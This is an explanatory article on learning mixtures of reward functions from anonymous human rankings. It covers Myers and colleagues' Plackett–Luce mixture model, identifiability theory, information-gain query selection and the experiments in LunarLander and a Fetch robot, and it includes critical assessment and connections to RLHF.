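# Learning multimodal reward functions from human rankings when preferences differ

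## When one reward function cannot describe what people want

In robotics and machine learning, reward learning means inferring from human feedback what people want a system to do. The system learns a reward function, a rule that gives higher scores to behaviours a person prefers. Suppose a robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The top shelf has some room, but the household keeps cooked meals there. The middle shelf is for fruit but is already full, so the robot may knock other fruit off it. The bottom shelf has plenty of space, but it is for toys. People disagree about which shelf is best, and more information about the shelves would not settle the disagreement.

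Vivek Myers, Erdem Bıyık, Nima Anari and Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford University used this example in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, presented at the fifth Conference on Robot Learning in November 2021. The paper is about how a robot can learn several reward functions at once from people who disagree. People rank a handful of robot behaviours from best to worst, and the algorithm receives the rankings without any record of who gave them. "Multimodal" here means that the reward has several distinct forms, or modes, rather than the usual AI sense of combining text, images and sound.

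A multimodal reward also differs from a single reward function with several peaks. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the work, explains the difference with a driving example. A car begins a left turn while a truck hides an oncoming car. An aggressive driver speeds up and clears the junction in time. A timid driver moves slowly and brakes hard as soon as the other car appears. Both avoid a crash, but something in between may cause one. A single nonlinear reward can represent this with two peaks and a dip between them, but it must still rank one peak above the other. In data from a mixed group of drivers, some rankings put aggressive above timid and others put timid above aggressive, and a multimodal model can represent both.

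### From a trajectory to a ranking

A trajectory, written ξ, is one complete run of the robot's states and actions, such as one way of putting the banana on a shelf. The reward does not apply to the raw sequence. The designers first reduce it to a list of measured features, Φ(ξ), and the reward is a weighted sum of these:

$$R(\xi) = \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

The robot has to learn the weights ω. For the banana task, Myers and colleagues used 13 features. Three mark the shelf, one records whether the robot avoided knocking anything down, and the other nine describe the movement's speed, where the gripper holds the banana, and where the banana ends up.

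A reward that is linear in its features can still express a taste for moderate movement, because the feature list includes both the speed value and speed × (1 − speed), which peaks when the speed value is one half. The main restriction is that the designers fix the features beforehand, so no choice of weights can capture a preference about something that is not on the list.

A close parallel is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's judgments of a language model's answers and then train the language model to score well on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses the same linear form for the reward. Its features are numbers that the language model computes from the prompt and the answer, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B.

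People do not apply their own reward function perfectly, so the model needs to allow for slips. For a choice between two items the standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{e^{R(\xi_1)}}{e^{R(\xi_1)} + e^{R(\xi_2)}}$$

An item's choice weight is e raised to the power of its reward. The chance that a person picks the item is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options. When there are two options, equal rewards give each a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change these chances, so comparisons can only reveal differences between rewards.

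The Plackett–Luce model extends this to a ranking of K trajectories. The person picks a favourite from all K, then a favourite among the rest, and so on until none is left. If the subscripts follow the person's order, from best to worst, the probability of the whole ranking is a product:

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2 \succ \dots \succ \xi_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R(\xi_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{R(\xi_j)}}$$

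*Modelling rankings in R* (2018) explains that the model derives from Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available.

### Several rewards in one population

Myers and colleagues assume that the answers come from M reward functions, each with its own weights. Their word for one of these is "expert"; "component" is safer, because it may stand for a person, a group or a task. Component m has a share αₘ, the fraction of answers that come from it, and the shares add up to 1. Each answer arises in two steps. Chance selects a component, with probability αₘ, and that component's reward then produces a ranking by the Plackett–Luce rule. The probability of a ranking x in reply to a query Q (the set of K trajectories on show) is therefore

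$$P(x \mid Q) = \alpha_1 P_1(x \mid Q) + \alpha_2 P_2(x \mid Q) + \dots + \alpha_M P_M(x \mid Q)$$

Here Pₘ(x | Q) is the Plackett–Luce product given above, with component m's own reward, ωₘ · Φ(ξ), in place of R(ξ).

The robot sees only the rankings, and from them it has to recover every ωₘ and every αₘ.

Statisticians had already used mixtures to study votes. *A mixture of experts model for rank data* (2009) found four voting blocs in the Irish electorate a month before the 1997 presidential election, and it cites earlier work that found groups among applicants to Irish colleges. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, so a model can give each one a score. A robot can put down a banana in any number of ways, so a reward function needs to score trajectories that nobody has ranked, which it can do by putting weights on their features. Myers and colleagues believed theirs was the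 first work to learn such a reward with a mixture of Plackett–Luce models.

Some invented numbers make the formula concrete. Take three trajectories that differ only in the shelf. Component A, with a share of 0.6, gives top, middle and bottom the choice weights 6, 3 and 1 (as rewards, 1.79, 1.10 and 0). Component B, with a share of 0.4, gives them 1, 3 and 6. Under A the ranking top, middle, bottom has probability 6/10 × 3/4 = 0.45. Under B it has probability 1/10 × 3/9 = 0.033. Overall that makes 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.033 = 0.283. Since A contributes 0.27 of the 0.283, the ranking came from A with probability 0.95. The same sums for all six rankings give:

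| Ranking | Under A | Under B | Overall | Chance that it came from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top, middle, bottom | 0.450 | 0.033 | 0.283 | 0.95 |
| Top, bottom, middle | 0.150 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.77 |
| Middle, top, bottom | 0.257 | 0.043 | 0.171 | 0.90 |
| Middle, bottom, top | 0.043 | 0.257 | 0.129 | 0.20 |
| Bottom, top, middle | 0.067 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.40 |
| Bottom, middle, top | 0.033 | 0.450 | 0.200 | 0.10 |

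So one ranking is often enough to tell which component a person was using, though the ranking "bottom, top, middle" leaves the odds close to even.

If we ignore the components and count wins in pairs, top beats middle 50% of the time, top beats bottom 57% of the time, and middle beats bottom 58% of the time. These figures understate how much people care where the banana goes, because A favours top over bottom 86% of the time and B favours bottom over top just as often. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons gives choice weights of about 1.36 for top, 1.38 for middle and 1 for bottom. It therefore ranks the middle shelf, which is full, slightly ahead of the top, although the middle is neither component's favourite.

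More data would not help, because a single-reward model cannot represent these preferences. When people choose between only the top and middle shelves, they pick each half the time. When all three shelves are available, they choose top first 40% of the time and middle first 30% of the time. Adding the third shelf changes the odds between top and middle, which Luce's axiom rules out. Each component obeys the axiom but the population as a whole does not, so no single set of choice weights can reproduce its answers. A choice between two items cannot show this effect, which may be partly why the method uses rankings.

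### Why not sort the data first?

Learning a separate reward for each mode requires a way to split the data by mode. In the banana task, one could easily sort the answers by favourite shelf. Myers and colleagues argue that other tasks have no such clear criterion. In driving data, for example, it is unclear what should count as timid and what as aggressive.

Fitting one reward per person avoids the labelling but leaves little data for each person. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) trained a reward model on 26,876 preference pairs from 1,391 participants in PRISM, a public collection of people's judgments of chatbot answers. That is about 19 either-or answers per person, which would be little evidence even for the 13 weights of the banana task.

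This objection has limits. Raj also fitted two numbers to each person, an offset and a slope that describe how the person uses a 0–100 rating scale. Compared with one fit for everybody, this cut the error in predicting people's ratings by 7.0%, or by 8.6% when each person's numbers were also pulled towards the population average. So individual fits can help if they have few parameters and also draw on other people's data. But an offset and a positive slope never change the order of a person's answers, so they can correct for harsh or generous raters but not for two people who want opposite things.

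The other objection to personal rewards is that one person can have several modes, which no amount of data would change. Myers and colleagues give the example of a driver who is usually timid but gets more aggressive when in a hurry. A single reward for that driver would blend the two modes, and the banana problem would recur within one person. Much the same happens when one person gives feedback on two different tasks.

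A mixture copes with this because it assigns a component to each answer, regardless of who gave it. If one person supplies ten rankings, the model treats them as ten separate draws, although most of them probably came from the same component. This discards useful information when the identities are known. Bıyık recovers some of it in a related model, in which a person's current mood helps predict their next one, as when a driver stuck behind a slow car grows impatient. However, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* that in many real settings the identities are unavailable, or nobody can reliably match them to the answers.

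### Disagreement as noise

Five years after the Stanford paper, researchers still usually assume one reward for everybody. Kalra and colleagues observe that most RLHF methods assume a single underlying reward and so in effect treat disagreement among annotators as noise; they cite the 2021 work as an exception. Liu and colleagues trace the assumption to the standard preference formula, which has no term for the annotator. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) likewise describes the typical pipeline for language models as collecting comparisons, pooling them, fitting one scalar reward and optimising against it.

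A common partial fix, which Liu and colleagues also describe, multiplies the reward by a reliability number for each annotator. A high number means that the person's choices follow the reward closely, and a number near zero means that the person is guessing. This accounts for careless people but not for people who want something else, because everyone still shares one order of preference. If the shared reward in the banana example is A's, and reliability can't be negative, the best available description of B's members is that they answer at random, even though they are as consistent as A's members.

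Some newer work drops the shared reward. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes a population of human types, where each type has its own weights on common features and chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule. This is nearly the same description of people as in the 2021 work, applied to language models.

Still, some disagreement is noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes a growing literature that treats some disagreement as legitimate differences in values, but argues that some answers come from people who have no preference on the matter. A mixture can fit such answers with a component whose weights are all close to zero. Researchers therefore have to check a second component's weights before treating it as evidence of a second set of values.

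## Asking for rankings and fitting the mixture

In reward learning, researchers usually show a person two trajectories and ask which is better. If people disagree and their answers are anonymous, these comparisons can hide the disagreement completely.

Suppose half the people give three trajectories the choice weights 9, 3 and 1, and the other half give them 1, 3 and 9. The first half prefer the first trajectory to the second 75% of the time, and the other half do so 25% of the time, for an average of 50%. The other two pairs also average 50%. A population that was indifferent between the trajectories would produce the same answers, so we could not tell the two populations apart from pairwise comparisons, however many we collected.

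A ranking of all three trajectories can distinguish these two halves from a group of indifferent people. Both halves give the second trajectory 3 of the 13 units of weight, so it comes first in 23% of rankings, compared with 33% among indifferent people. A ranking also shows which comparisons came from the same person, which separate anonymous pairs do not. Someone who puts the first trajectory above the second probably belongs to the first half, and so is likely to put the second above the third. Of the rankings that put the first above the second, 54% also put the second above the third, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent.

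### How many trajectories to rank

A mixture model is identifiable if two different sets of rewards and shares never produce the same distribution of answers. Sets count as the same if they differ only in the components' names or by a constant added to all of one component's rewards. Generic identifiability is weaker because it allows exceptions of measure zero, which rewards and shares picked at random from a continuous range would almost surely avoid.

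Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, worked out how long a list people need to rank. With M components and at most 2M − 1 items, there are always some mixtures that nobody can tell apart. Three items are therefore too few to cover every mixture of two components. Four items are enough for two components, with no exceptions. For larger mixtures they proved a generic guarantee, which holds for K items, with K at least 6, when

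$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor!$$

The brackets round down and the exclamation mark is a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The formula gives 2 components for six items, 6 for eight and 24 for ten. Zhao and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis of an Irish election fitted four voting blocs to rankings of only five candidates. Neither result covers that case, so a quite different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

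Myers and colleagues used queries of six trajectories for two components, partly to meet this condition and partly to get more information from each answer. They treat the condition as a requirement and worry that long rankings will take too much of people's time when M is large. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and four items are enough for two components. People may not have to rank everything they see, either. Zhao and Xia (2019) proved in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* that an ordered top three from a longer list can identify two components, and so can favourites chosen from sets of two, three and four.

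The 2016 theorems assume that people rank the whole list, but a robot may have hundreds of trajectories and show only K at a time. Myers and colleagues extend the generic guarantee to this case by contradiction. Suppose two different mixtures gave the same distribution of answers to every query of K trajectories. They would have to differ in their shares or in the gap between the rewards some component assigns to two trajectories. On a query containing those two trajectories, the mixtures would still differ but produce the same distribution of rankings, which the 2016 theorem rules out, apart from its exceptions. The guarantee assumes unlimited answers to every possible query, so it doesn't establish how much can be learned from a few dozen rankings.

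The 2016 theorem also leaves a gap, because it lets each item's reward vary freely, while the robot's rewards come from weights on features. With few features, the possible rewards can form a set of measure zero among all conceivable rewards, so all of them might be exceptions to the theorem. The guarantee still carries over if the trajectories differ in enough independent ways. For six trajectories, five independent feature differences are enough, because the weights can then produce any pattern of rewards. The banana task has 13 features, which leaves room for this. An extra simulation by Myers and colleagues used five components, six trajectories per query and only three features. That is too many components and too few features for the guarantee to apply, though the fit could still have succeeded.

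Zhao, Liu and Xia (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences*, studied mixtures with features directly. They found that strict identifiability fails for two or more components, and they give a condition under which two components are generically identifiable. They also show that weights can mislead even when the predictions are right. In their example, two customers with different incomes compare two cars, and one car is both more expensive and more economical. Under one set of weights richer customers avoid high prices, and under another they prefer them, yet both sets predict the same choices. The banana task has a mild version of this problem. Every trajectory uses exactly one shelf, so adding 1 to all three shelf weights raises every reward by 1 and doesn't change any answer.

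### Can pairs ever be enough?

Myers and colleagues justify rankings with a stronger claim: they read the 2016 results as implying that methods based on pairs cannot extend to several rewards, in the sense that one can construct cases where pairs fail. Such cases do exist, including the two opposed halves. But the 2016 theorem is about people who rank a complete list, so it covers pairs only when there are two items to compare. A few constructed failures are also a weak reason to rule out pairs, since the guarantee for rankings allows exceptions too when there are more than two components.

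A year later, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that two Bradley–Terry components over five or more items are generically identifiable from anonymous pairs alone, even if the shares are unknown. Counting the unknowns and the equations, one for each pair, makes this plausible. Only the ratios between choice weights matter, so one item's weight can be fixed at 1 in each component. Four items then give seven unknowns (six weights and one share) but only six equations, while five items give nine unknowns and ten equations. Counting can't show that the equations have a single solution, so Zhang and colleagues turned them into polynomials, checked one numerical case by computer algebra, and used algebraic geometry to extend the result to almost all cases.

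The exceptions include any two groups with exactly opposite rewards, whatever their shares. If 60% of people use the weights 9, 3, 1 and 40% use 1, 3, 9, the choice probabilities for every pair are the same as if 20% used 9, 3, 1 and the other 80% were indifferent, because the smaller group cancels out two thirds of the larger one. Nearly opposite groups are identifiable in principle, but identifying them could take an enormous number of pairs. The theorem also covers only two components, and it leaves open whether any algorithm can recover them efficiently.

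Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) appear to contradict this result in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They argue that pairs are insufficient for learning diverse preferences, however large the dataset, if each person answers only once. Their rewards are linear in features, like the robot's, but they allow any distribution of weights across the population. Their proof uses the same cancellation, in which every pair splits evenly if half the people have weights ω and half have −ω. Such cancellation is not rare in a population with a smooth spread of tastes, because there will usually be some people near ω and some near −ω, and pairs reveal nothing about how strongly those people feel.

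According to a theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, a single choice from three options per person is enough. The theorem requires features that vary continuously in all directions and do not depend on who is answering, as well as a technical condition on the spread of tastes. A fixed catalogue of robot trajectories does not meet the continuity requirement, because a shelf feature is either 0 or 1.

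Another test of the idea used three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites. In 58% of cases, language models trained on choices among three options favoured the phrases that the opposed personalities preferred, compared with 52% and 55% for models trained on pairs. Models trained with the true labels and plenty of data reached 76% and 77%. The third option helped, but most of the gap between the models trained on pairs and those trained with true labels remained.

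*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives an even stronger negative result for a different model, in which people's utilities for a list of items follow a joint normal distribution with unknown means and correlations. For example, people who like independent films might also tend to like foreign ones (MIT News, *When it comes to predicting people's preferences*). Pairwise comparisons cannot determine these correlations, whatever their true values. Five items give ten pairs to compare, but the model has 13 unknowns, and the gap grows with longer lists. Rankings of three items at a time determine all the unknowns.

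*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) assumes the least. It treats each question separately, with no reward function connecting the answers. Anonymous either-or answers then determine only the average preference. A 50–50 split could come from groups with opposing preferences, from people choosing at random, or from people with no preference who had to pick something.

Their remedy is to ask the same person twice, which helps distinguish lasting disagreement from indifference. When the population is split into two halves with opposed preferences, two people picked at random disagree about how to order the first and third trajectories 50% of the time, but one person's two answers differ only 18% of the time. If everyone were indifferent, both figures would be 50%, so the gap between them measures lasting disagreement. This assumes that a person's second answer depends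 on their tastes and not on their first answer, which is doubtful if they remember what they said.

This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues, because their assumptions differ. With exactly two Bradley–Terry components and five items, nine parameters must reproduce ten pairwise frequencies, and few combinations of values can. A model that allows a continuum of tastes, free correlations or unconnected questions has more freedom than pairs can determine. Pairs can therefore be enough for two components, but only by relying heavily on the exact form of the model. Rankings give direct evidence of which preferences go together in one person, which is a better argument for using them than the claim that pairs cannot work.

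### Fitting the rewards and shares

The designers choose M before fitting. The robot chooses its next question based on what is still uncertain about the rewards and shares, so a single best fit would not be enough.

Myers and colleagues therefore use Bayesian inference. Their prior treats each weight as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and it makes all combinations of shares equally likely. The posterior multiplies this prior by the probability of every answer so far:

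$$P(\Theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto P(\Theta) \prod_{t} P(x^{(t)} \mid Q^{(t)}, \Theta)$$

Θ stands for all the weights and shares, and 𝒟 for the queries and answers so far. Each factor in the product is the mixture formula applied to one answer. The symbol ∝ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor, which is too hard to compute.

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm avoids computing the posterior's normalizing constant. It starts from some value of Θ, proposes a small random change, and compares the posterior at the two points. It moves to the new point if that point is more probable, and otherwise moves with probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. The constant cancels in this ratio. Over a long run, the algorithm visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

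Myers and colleagues sample from the posterior by running 100 chains of 200 steps each and keeping only the last state of each one. The usual method is to run a single long chain, discard the beginning and keep a state every so often, but it works badly here because the posterior has several separate peaks. Swapping the components' names leaves the posterior unchanged, so with two distinct components every peak has a matching one. A chain that takes small steps rarely crosses the low-probability regions between peaks. Running many chains lets different chains settle on different peaks, and keeping only their last states avoids treating successive, closely related states of one chain as separate samples.

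A toy problem illustrates the benefit of running many short chains instead of one long one. The mixture has two components with equal shares and one weight each, and the two answers received so far contradict each other. A single chain of 2,000 steps covered the peaks unevenly. A hundred chains of 20 steps, which is the same amount of work, spread the samples much more evenly. The drawback is that where a short chain ends depends partly on where it started, so a minor peak may get too many samples.

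The swapped names also affect the final estimate. Myers and colleagues mention the posterior average as one option. But if the true rewards are A and B, the posterior is symmetric, so component 1 is A in half of it and B in the other half. Unless someone first matches the names across samples, averaging turns each component into a blend of A and B, which a mixture is supposed to avoid. The experiments use maximum-likelihood estimates, which do not have this problem.

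### Choosing the next query

People will answer only so many queries, so the robot should ask the ones that teach it most. Myers and colleagues score a query by its information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about Θ on average:

$$I(X; \Theta \mid Q, \mathcal{D}) = H(\Theta \mid \mathcal{D}) - \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[H(\Theta \mid Q, x, \mathcal{D})\big]$$

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Used directly, this formula would require a new posterior for each of the 720 possible rankings of six trajectories. Bayes' rule offers a shortcut. An answer x multiplies the probability of Θ by P(x | Q, Θ) / P(x | Q, 𝒟), so the same quantity equals

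$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\Theta}\left[\log \frac{P(x \mid Q, \Theta)}{P(x \mid Q, \mathcal{D})}\right]$$

The denominator is the average prediction over the posterior. A query therefore scores well if the candidates for Θ make confident predictions that differ. The mixture formula already accounts for uncertainty about who will answer.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and one gives a 90% chance of "yes" to a yes-or-no question while the other gives 10%. Overall, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty. Someone who knew the right hypothesis would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the question yields 0.53 bits of information about which hypothesis is right. If both hypotheses give "yes" a 50% chance, knowing the right one doesn't help predict the answer, so the question yields no information.

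To estimate the gain, the robot uses its 100 posterior samples. It simulates one answer xᵢ from each sample Θᵢ and looks for the query that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{100}\left[\log \sum_{j=1}^{100} P(x_i \mid Q, \Theta_j) - \log P(x_i \mid Q, \Theta_i)\right]$$

Apart from a constant and a scale factor, this is the estimated information gain with its sign reversed.

The banana task has 351 recorded trajectories, and there are about 2.5 trillion ways to choose six of them, so the robot cannot try every query. Myers and colleagues search by simulated annealing, which starts from some query and repeatedly swaps one trajectory for another. It keeps any swap that improves the score and sometimes keeps one that makes it worse, but less often as the search goes on. They run ten searches of 30 steps, which cover only about 300 candidates, and take the best query found. The result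 is probably a good query but not the best one.

Volume removal, an older rule in robotics, instead multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance that the hypothesis gave to the observed answer, without rescaling the results to add up to 1. The total shrinks, and the rule selects the query with the largest expected shrinkage. In the example above, both questions shrink the total by half, so the useful question and the useless one tie. If the second hypothesis gives "yes" a 20% chance instead of 10%, the rule selects the useless question. Its expected shrinkage is 50%, compared with 49.5% for the useful question, although it yields no information and the useful question yields 0.40 bits.

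The extreme case is a query of six almost identical trajectories. All 720 rankings are then about equally likely, so any answer removes about 719/720 of the total, but the robot learns almost nothing.

Both rules are greedy: they pick the best next query without planning further ahead. Finding the best whole sequence is NP-hard, so it is infeasible in practice for large problems, even with a single reward and pairwise comparisons. Greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible result if a query's expected value can only fall as other answers come in. Volume removal has this property, but the guarantee then applies to volume, and the examples show that volume can shrink without the robot learning anything.

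Information gain lacks the property, because a surprising answer can make a later question more valuable. Suppose the robot gives one hypothesis a 90% chance and two others 5% each. A question would get "yes" under the first two hypotheses and "no" under the third, so it would provide 0.29 bits of information on average. If the answer to another question rules out the first hypothesis, the same question would provide 1 bit. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that greedy selection can do much worse than the best plan in contrived cases, so the justification for using it here has to come from experiments.

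## Tests in simulation, on robot recordings and with people

Myers and colleagues tested the method in two settings. One is LunarLander, a simple simulated game where a spacecraft has to reach a landing pad. To get a varied set of flights, they made up ten random reward functions, trained a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on each, and recorded 100 flights by each policy. They described each of the 1,000 flights with eight features, including how much the craft tilted and rotated, the length and duration of the flight, the final vertical speed, and whether the craft landed on the pad without its body touching the ground.

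The other setting is the banana task, recorded on a real Fetch robot. It has 351 trajectories, one for each combination of three shelves, three speeds, three places to grip the banana and 13 positions on the shelf. It uses the 13 features already described.

### Three ways to measure success

The squared error compares the learned weights with the true ones:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert \omega^*_m - \hat{\omega}_m \rVert^2$$

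Here ω* stands for the true weights and ω̂ for the learned ones. The components' labels are arbitrary, so the calculation first matches learned components to true ones by best fit. Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so this measure works only with simulated experts.

The squared error in the weights is also a poor guide to behaviour. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that many different weights can lead to the same behaviour and distances between weights correlate poorly with differences in how the rewards work. In the banana task, for example, raising all three shelf weights equally changes the squared error without changing any ranking.

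The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to rankings not used to fit it, so values closer to zero mean better predictions. Guessing uniformly among the 720 possible rankings scores ln(1/720) = −6.58. Even a perfect model would score below zero, because people's choices are partly random and the component that produces each ranking is unknown. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, uncertainty about the component can lower the score by up to 0.67. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) notes that the log-likelihood does not require the true weights, but is hard to interpret directly and so is better suited to comparing methods.

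For the third measure, Myers and colleagues trained a policy on each learned reward, ran it in LunarLander, and scored its flights with the matching true reward. They used this measure only in LunarLander because training the real Fetch robot by trial and error would have been infeasible and unsafe.

### Simulated experts

Myers and colleagues compared learning one reward function with learning two by simulating 100 pairs of experts with random reward weights and mixture shares. Each pair answered 15 random queries, each a set of six trajectories to rank. The two-component model's squared error fell as the number of answers grew. The single-reward model's median error stayed roughly flat, and its average error rose erratically, mostly because of pairs whose weights were far apart. Myers and colleagues conclude that multimodal learning is necessary when the data come from a mixture.

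However, the squared error all but guarantees this result. A single-reward model has to use the same weights for both experts, so the best it can do is choose the midpoint between them. Its error is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \omega^*_1 - \omega^*_2 \rVert^2$$

For experts with random weights like these, the lowest error a single-reward model can reach averages 8 in LunarLander and 13 on Fetch, one unit per feature. A model that learned nothing and set every weight to zero would average 16 and 26, so even unlimited data could only halve the single-reward model's error on average. A mixture's error can get close to zero if the data determine the weights. The comparison doesn't measure how much worse a single reward is at predicting answers or guiding a robot.

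The fall in the mixture's error is more informative, because it shows that 15 rankings were enough for the model to make progress.

The next simulation varied how the robot chose its queries, using 75 pairs of experts and fitting a mixture every time. Any sensible method should do equally well after enough queries, so Myers and colleagues compared the areas under the learning curves, which reflect how early each method improves. In LunarLander, information gain did better than both random selection and volume removal on squared error and log-likelihood (p < 0.005). It needed about 35% fewer queries than random selection and about 60% fewer than volume removal to reach the same final log-likelihood.

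Volume removal did worse than random selection in LunarLander. This fits its known tendency to choose sets of similar trajectories, since the 1,000 flights came from only ten policies and many were probably alike.

On the Fetch recordings, information gain needed about 25% fewer queries than either alternative to reach the same log-likelihood, and its advantage over the whole run was again significant (p < 0.005). But squared error did not differ significantly. Myers and colleagues suggest that there may have been too few trajectories, or that learning was easy because nearly all the trajectories had some features at their minimum or maximum. The shelf weights may also have added noise, because errors that no ranking can correct still count towards the squared error.

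Choosing queries by information gain also led to better flying. Myers and colleagues trained policies for all 150 rewards in the 75 pairs, and the policies based on information-gain queries earned more true reward than those based on random queries (p < 0.05). Scores varied widely between runs because some reward functions allow much higher scores than others, but both methods queried the same experts, so a paired test could detect the difference. The experiment didn't include a single-reward model, so it doesn't show how much a mixture improves behaviour.

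All these simulated experts matched the learner's assumptions. They followed the Plackett–Luce rule exactly, using only the listed features, and their weights came from the distribution that the robot used as its prior. The robot was also given the correct number of experts, two. These tests are a reasonable way to check that the algorithm works when its model is correct, but they don't show whether the model describes people well.

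Experts with independent random weights probably also differ more than two real people would. Most people presumably don't want the robot to knock fruit off the shelf, whichever shelf they prefer. In a separate driving study with ten people, Bıyık learned two reward functions per person, one for each of two moods, and found them very similar. The average reward under the two differed by only 6% to 12%. Bıyık suggests that legal driving leaves little room for variation, and that the simulator may not have been realistic enough to provoke anger or frustration. If two components are that similar, a mixture can't predict much better than a single reward.

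### Five components, and the wrong number of components

Myers and colleagues also tried the method on 250 artificial populations with five components each, the simulation that the identifiability guarantee doesn't cover. Choosing queries by information gain did far better than the other ways of choosing them, on both squared error and log-likelihood.

The set of trajectories made it easy for active selection to do better. Each of the 1,110 trajectories had three features, which varied widely in ten of the trajectories, much less in another 100, and hardly at all in the remaining 1,000. Only about one random query in 19 would contain any of the ten most varied trajectories, so most random queries asked people to rank trajectories that were nearly the same. The result shows that active selection matters a lot when most trajectories are alike. It does not establish that the algorithm recovered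 all five rewards, because a method can perform much better than the alternatives and still be far from the true rewards.

Myers and colleagues used the same setting to test what happens when the designers choose the wrong M. The true number was five, and they fitted models with one, three, five and seven components, with 100 runs for each. Five and seven gave the best log-likelihoods, but only the single-reward model did significantly worse. This is better evidence against a single reward than the squared-error comparison, because all four models were tested on the same task, predicting rankings, and any of them could have scored well.

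Myers and colleagues conclude that the method is fairly robust to the choice of M, as long as M is large enough. That holds for prediction, but the components may still be misleading. A model with three components must merge or omit some of the five true rewards, and a model with seven has at least two more than it needs. Designers who treated each component as a group of people would miscount the groups, even if the predictions were good.

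This result also casts doubt on the paper's suggestion for finding M. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that designers often won't know M in advance, and propose fitting the model with several values to reveal the true number. In their test, the log-likelihood showed that one reward was too few but did not clearly separate three, five and seven, so it could not identify the true number.

### Rankings from people

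Myers and colleagues then ran two online studies to test whether active queries also help with real people. In LunarLander, 24 participants each ranked 40 sets of six flights. The researchers selected 15 sets by information gain and 15 at random, and presented them in a mixed order. They also selected the last ten at random and used them to test the predictions. They left out volume removal to keep the sessions short.

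For each ranking, the participant received one of two randomly chosen instructions: land softly on the pad (probability 0.6) or stay in the air as long as possible (probability 0.4). The algorithm had no access to the instruction. Each participant therefore supplied rankings for both modes, and the disagreement in the data came from the instructions rather than from participants' own preferences.

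The Fetch study came closer to real disagreement. Its 26 participants worked in 13 pairs and watched short videos of the robot because pandemic rules kept them from attending in person. They read about the three shelves, learned that there was no correct choice, and stated their own preferences on a form. Each pair then answered 40 queries, divided as in LunarLander. One member was picked at random to answer each query, again with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Myers and colleagues do not report how many pairs wanted different shelves. If people picked a favourite shelf at random, about a third of the pairs would agree.

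In LunarLander, information gain took 9 or 10 queries to reach the log-likelihood that random selection reached after 15, about 35% fewer. On Fetch, it needed one or two fewer queries (about 10%), and both methods ended at a similar log-likelihood. Information gain had a significantly better area under the curve in both studies (p < 0.05). The reductions in queries are rough estimates read off average curves.

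In both studies, the number of mixture components was correct by design. Myers and colleagues fitted a separate mixture with M = 2 to each LunarLander participant and each Fetch pair, so no model combined answers from more than two people. The results therefore support active querying for a household of two, but they provide little evidence about a large population with an unknown number of groups.

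### Do people's answers need two rewards?

The user studies used a mixture with both ways of choosing queries, so they don't test whether the mixture was necessary. To test this, Myers and colleagues fitted a mixture and a single-reward baseline to each participant's or pair's 15 answers to random queries, and compared how well the two models predicted the ten test rankings. The results are in an appendix to their paper. The table gives the average log-likelihoods and the probability that each implies for a typical ranking, assuming the scores are natural logarithms per ranking.

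| Model | LunarLander | Fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of two rewards | −5.91 (1 in 370) | −4.70 (1 in 110) |
| Single-reward baseline | −8.23 (1 in 3,750) | −5.21 (1 in 180) |
| Uniform guessing | −6.58 (1 in 720) | −6.58 (1 in 720) |

The difference is highly significant in LunarLander (p = 0.0000006) but not significant on Fetch (p = 0.11), the only test with people's own preferences. The Fetch test had only 13 pairs, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the mixture's advantage on Fetch, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −0.1 to 1.2, which is consistent with anything from no benefit to a large one.

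The LunarLander result looks much stronger, but the baseline there did worse than guessing. This suggests the baseline was bad, because any single-reward model can match guessing by setting all its weights to zero.

This baseline adds up the features of the top trajectory from each ranking, then scales the total to a length of 1. It ignores the order of the other five trajectories and doesn't compare the top one with them. If all six trajectories have a high value for some feature, that feature gets a large weight even though it didn't affect the choice. The fixed length is also a problem when people's preferences conflict. An ordinary fit could shrink the weights in that case, but the baseline can't, and on LunarLander it made confident predictions that were often wrong.

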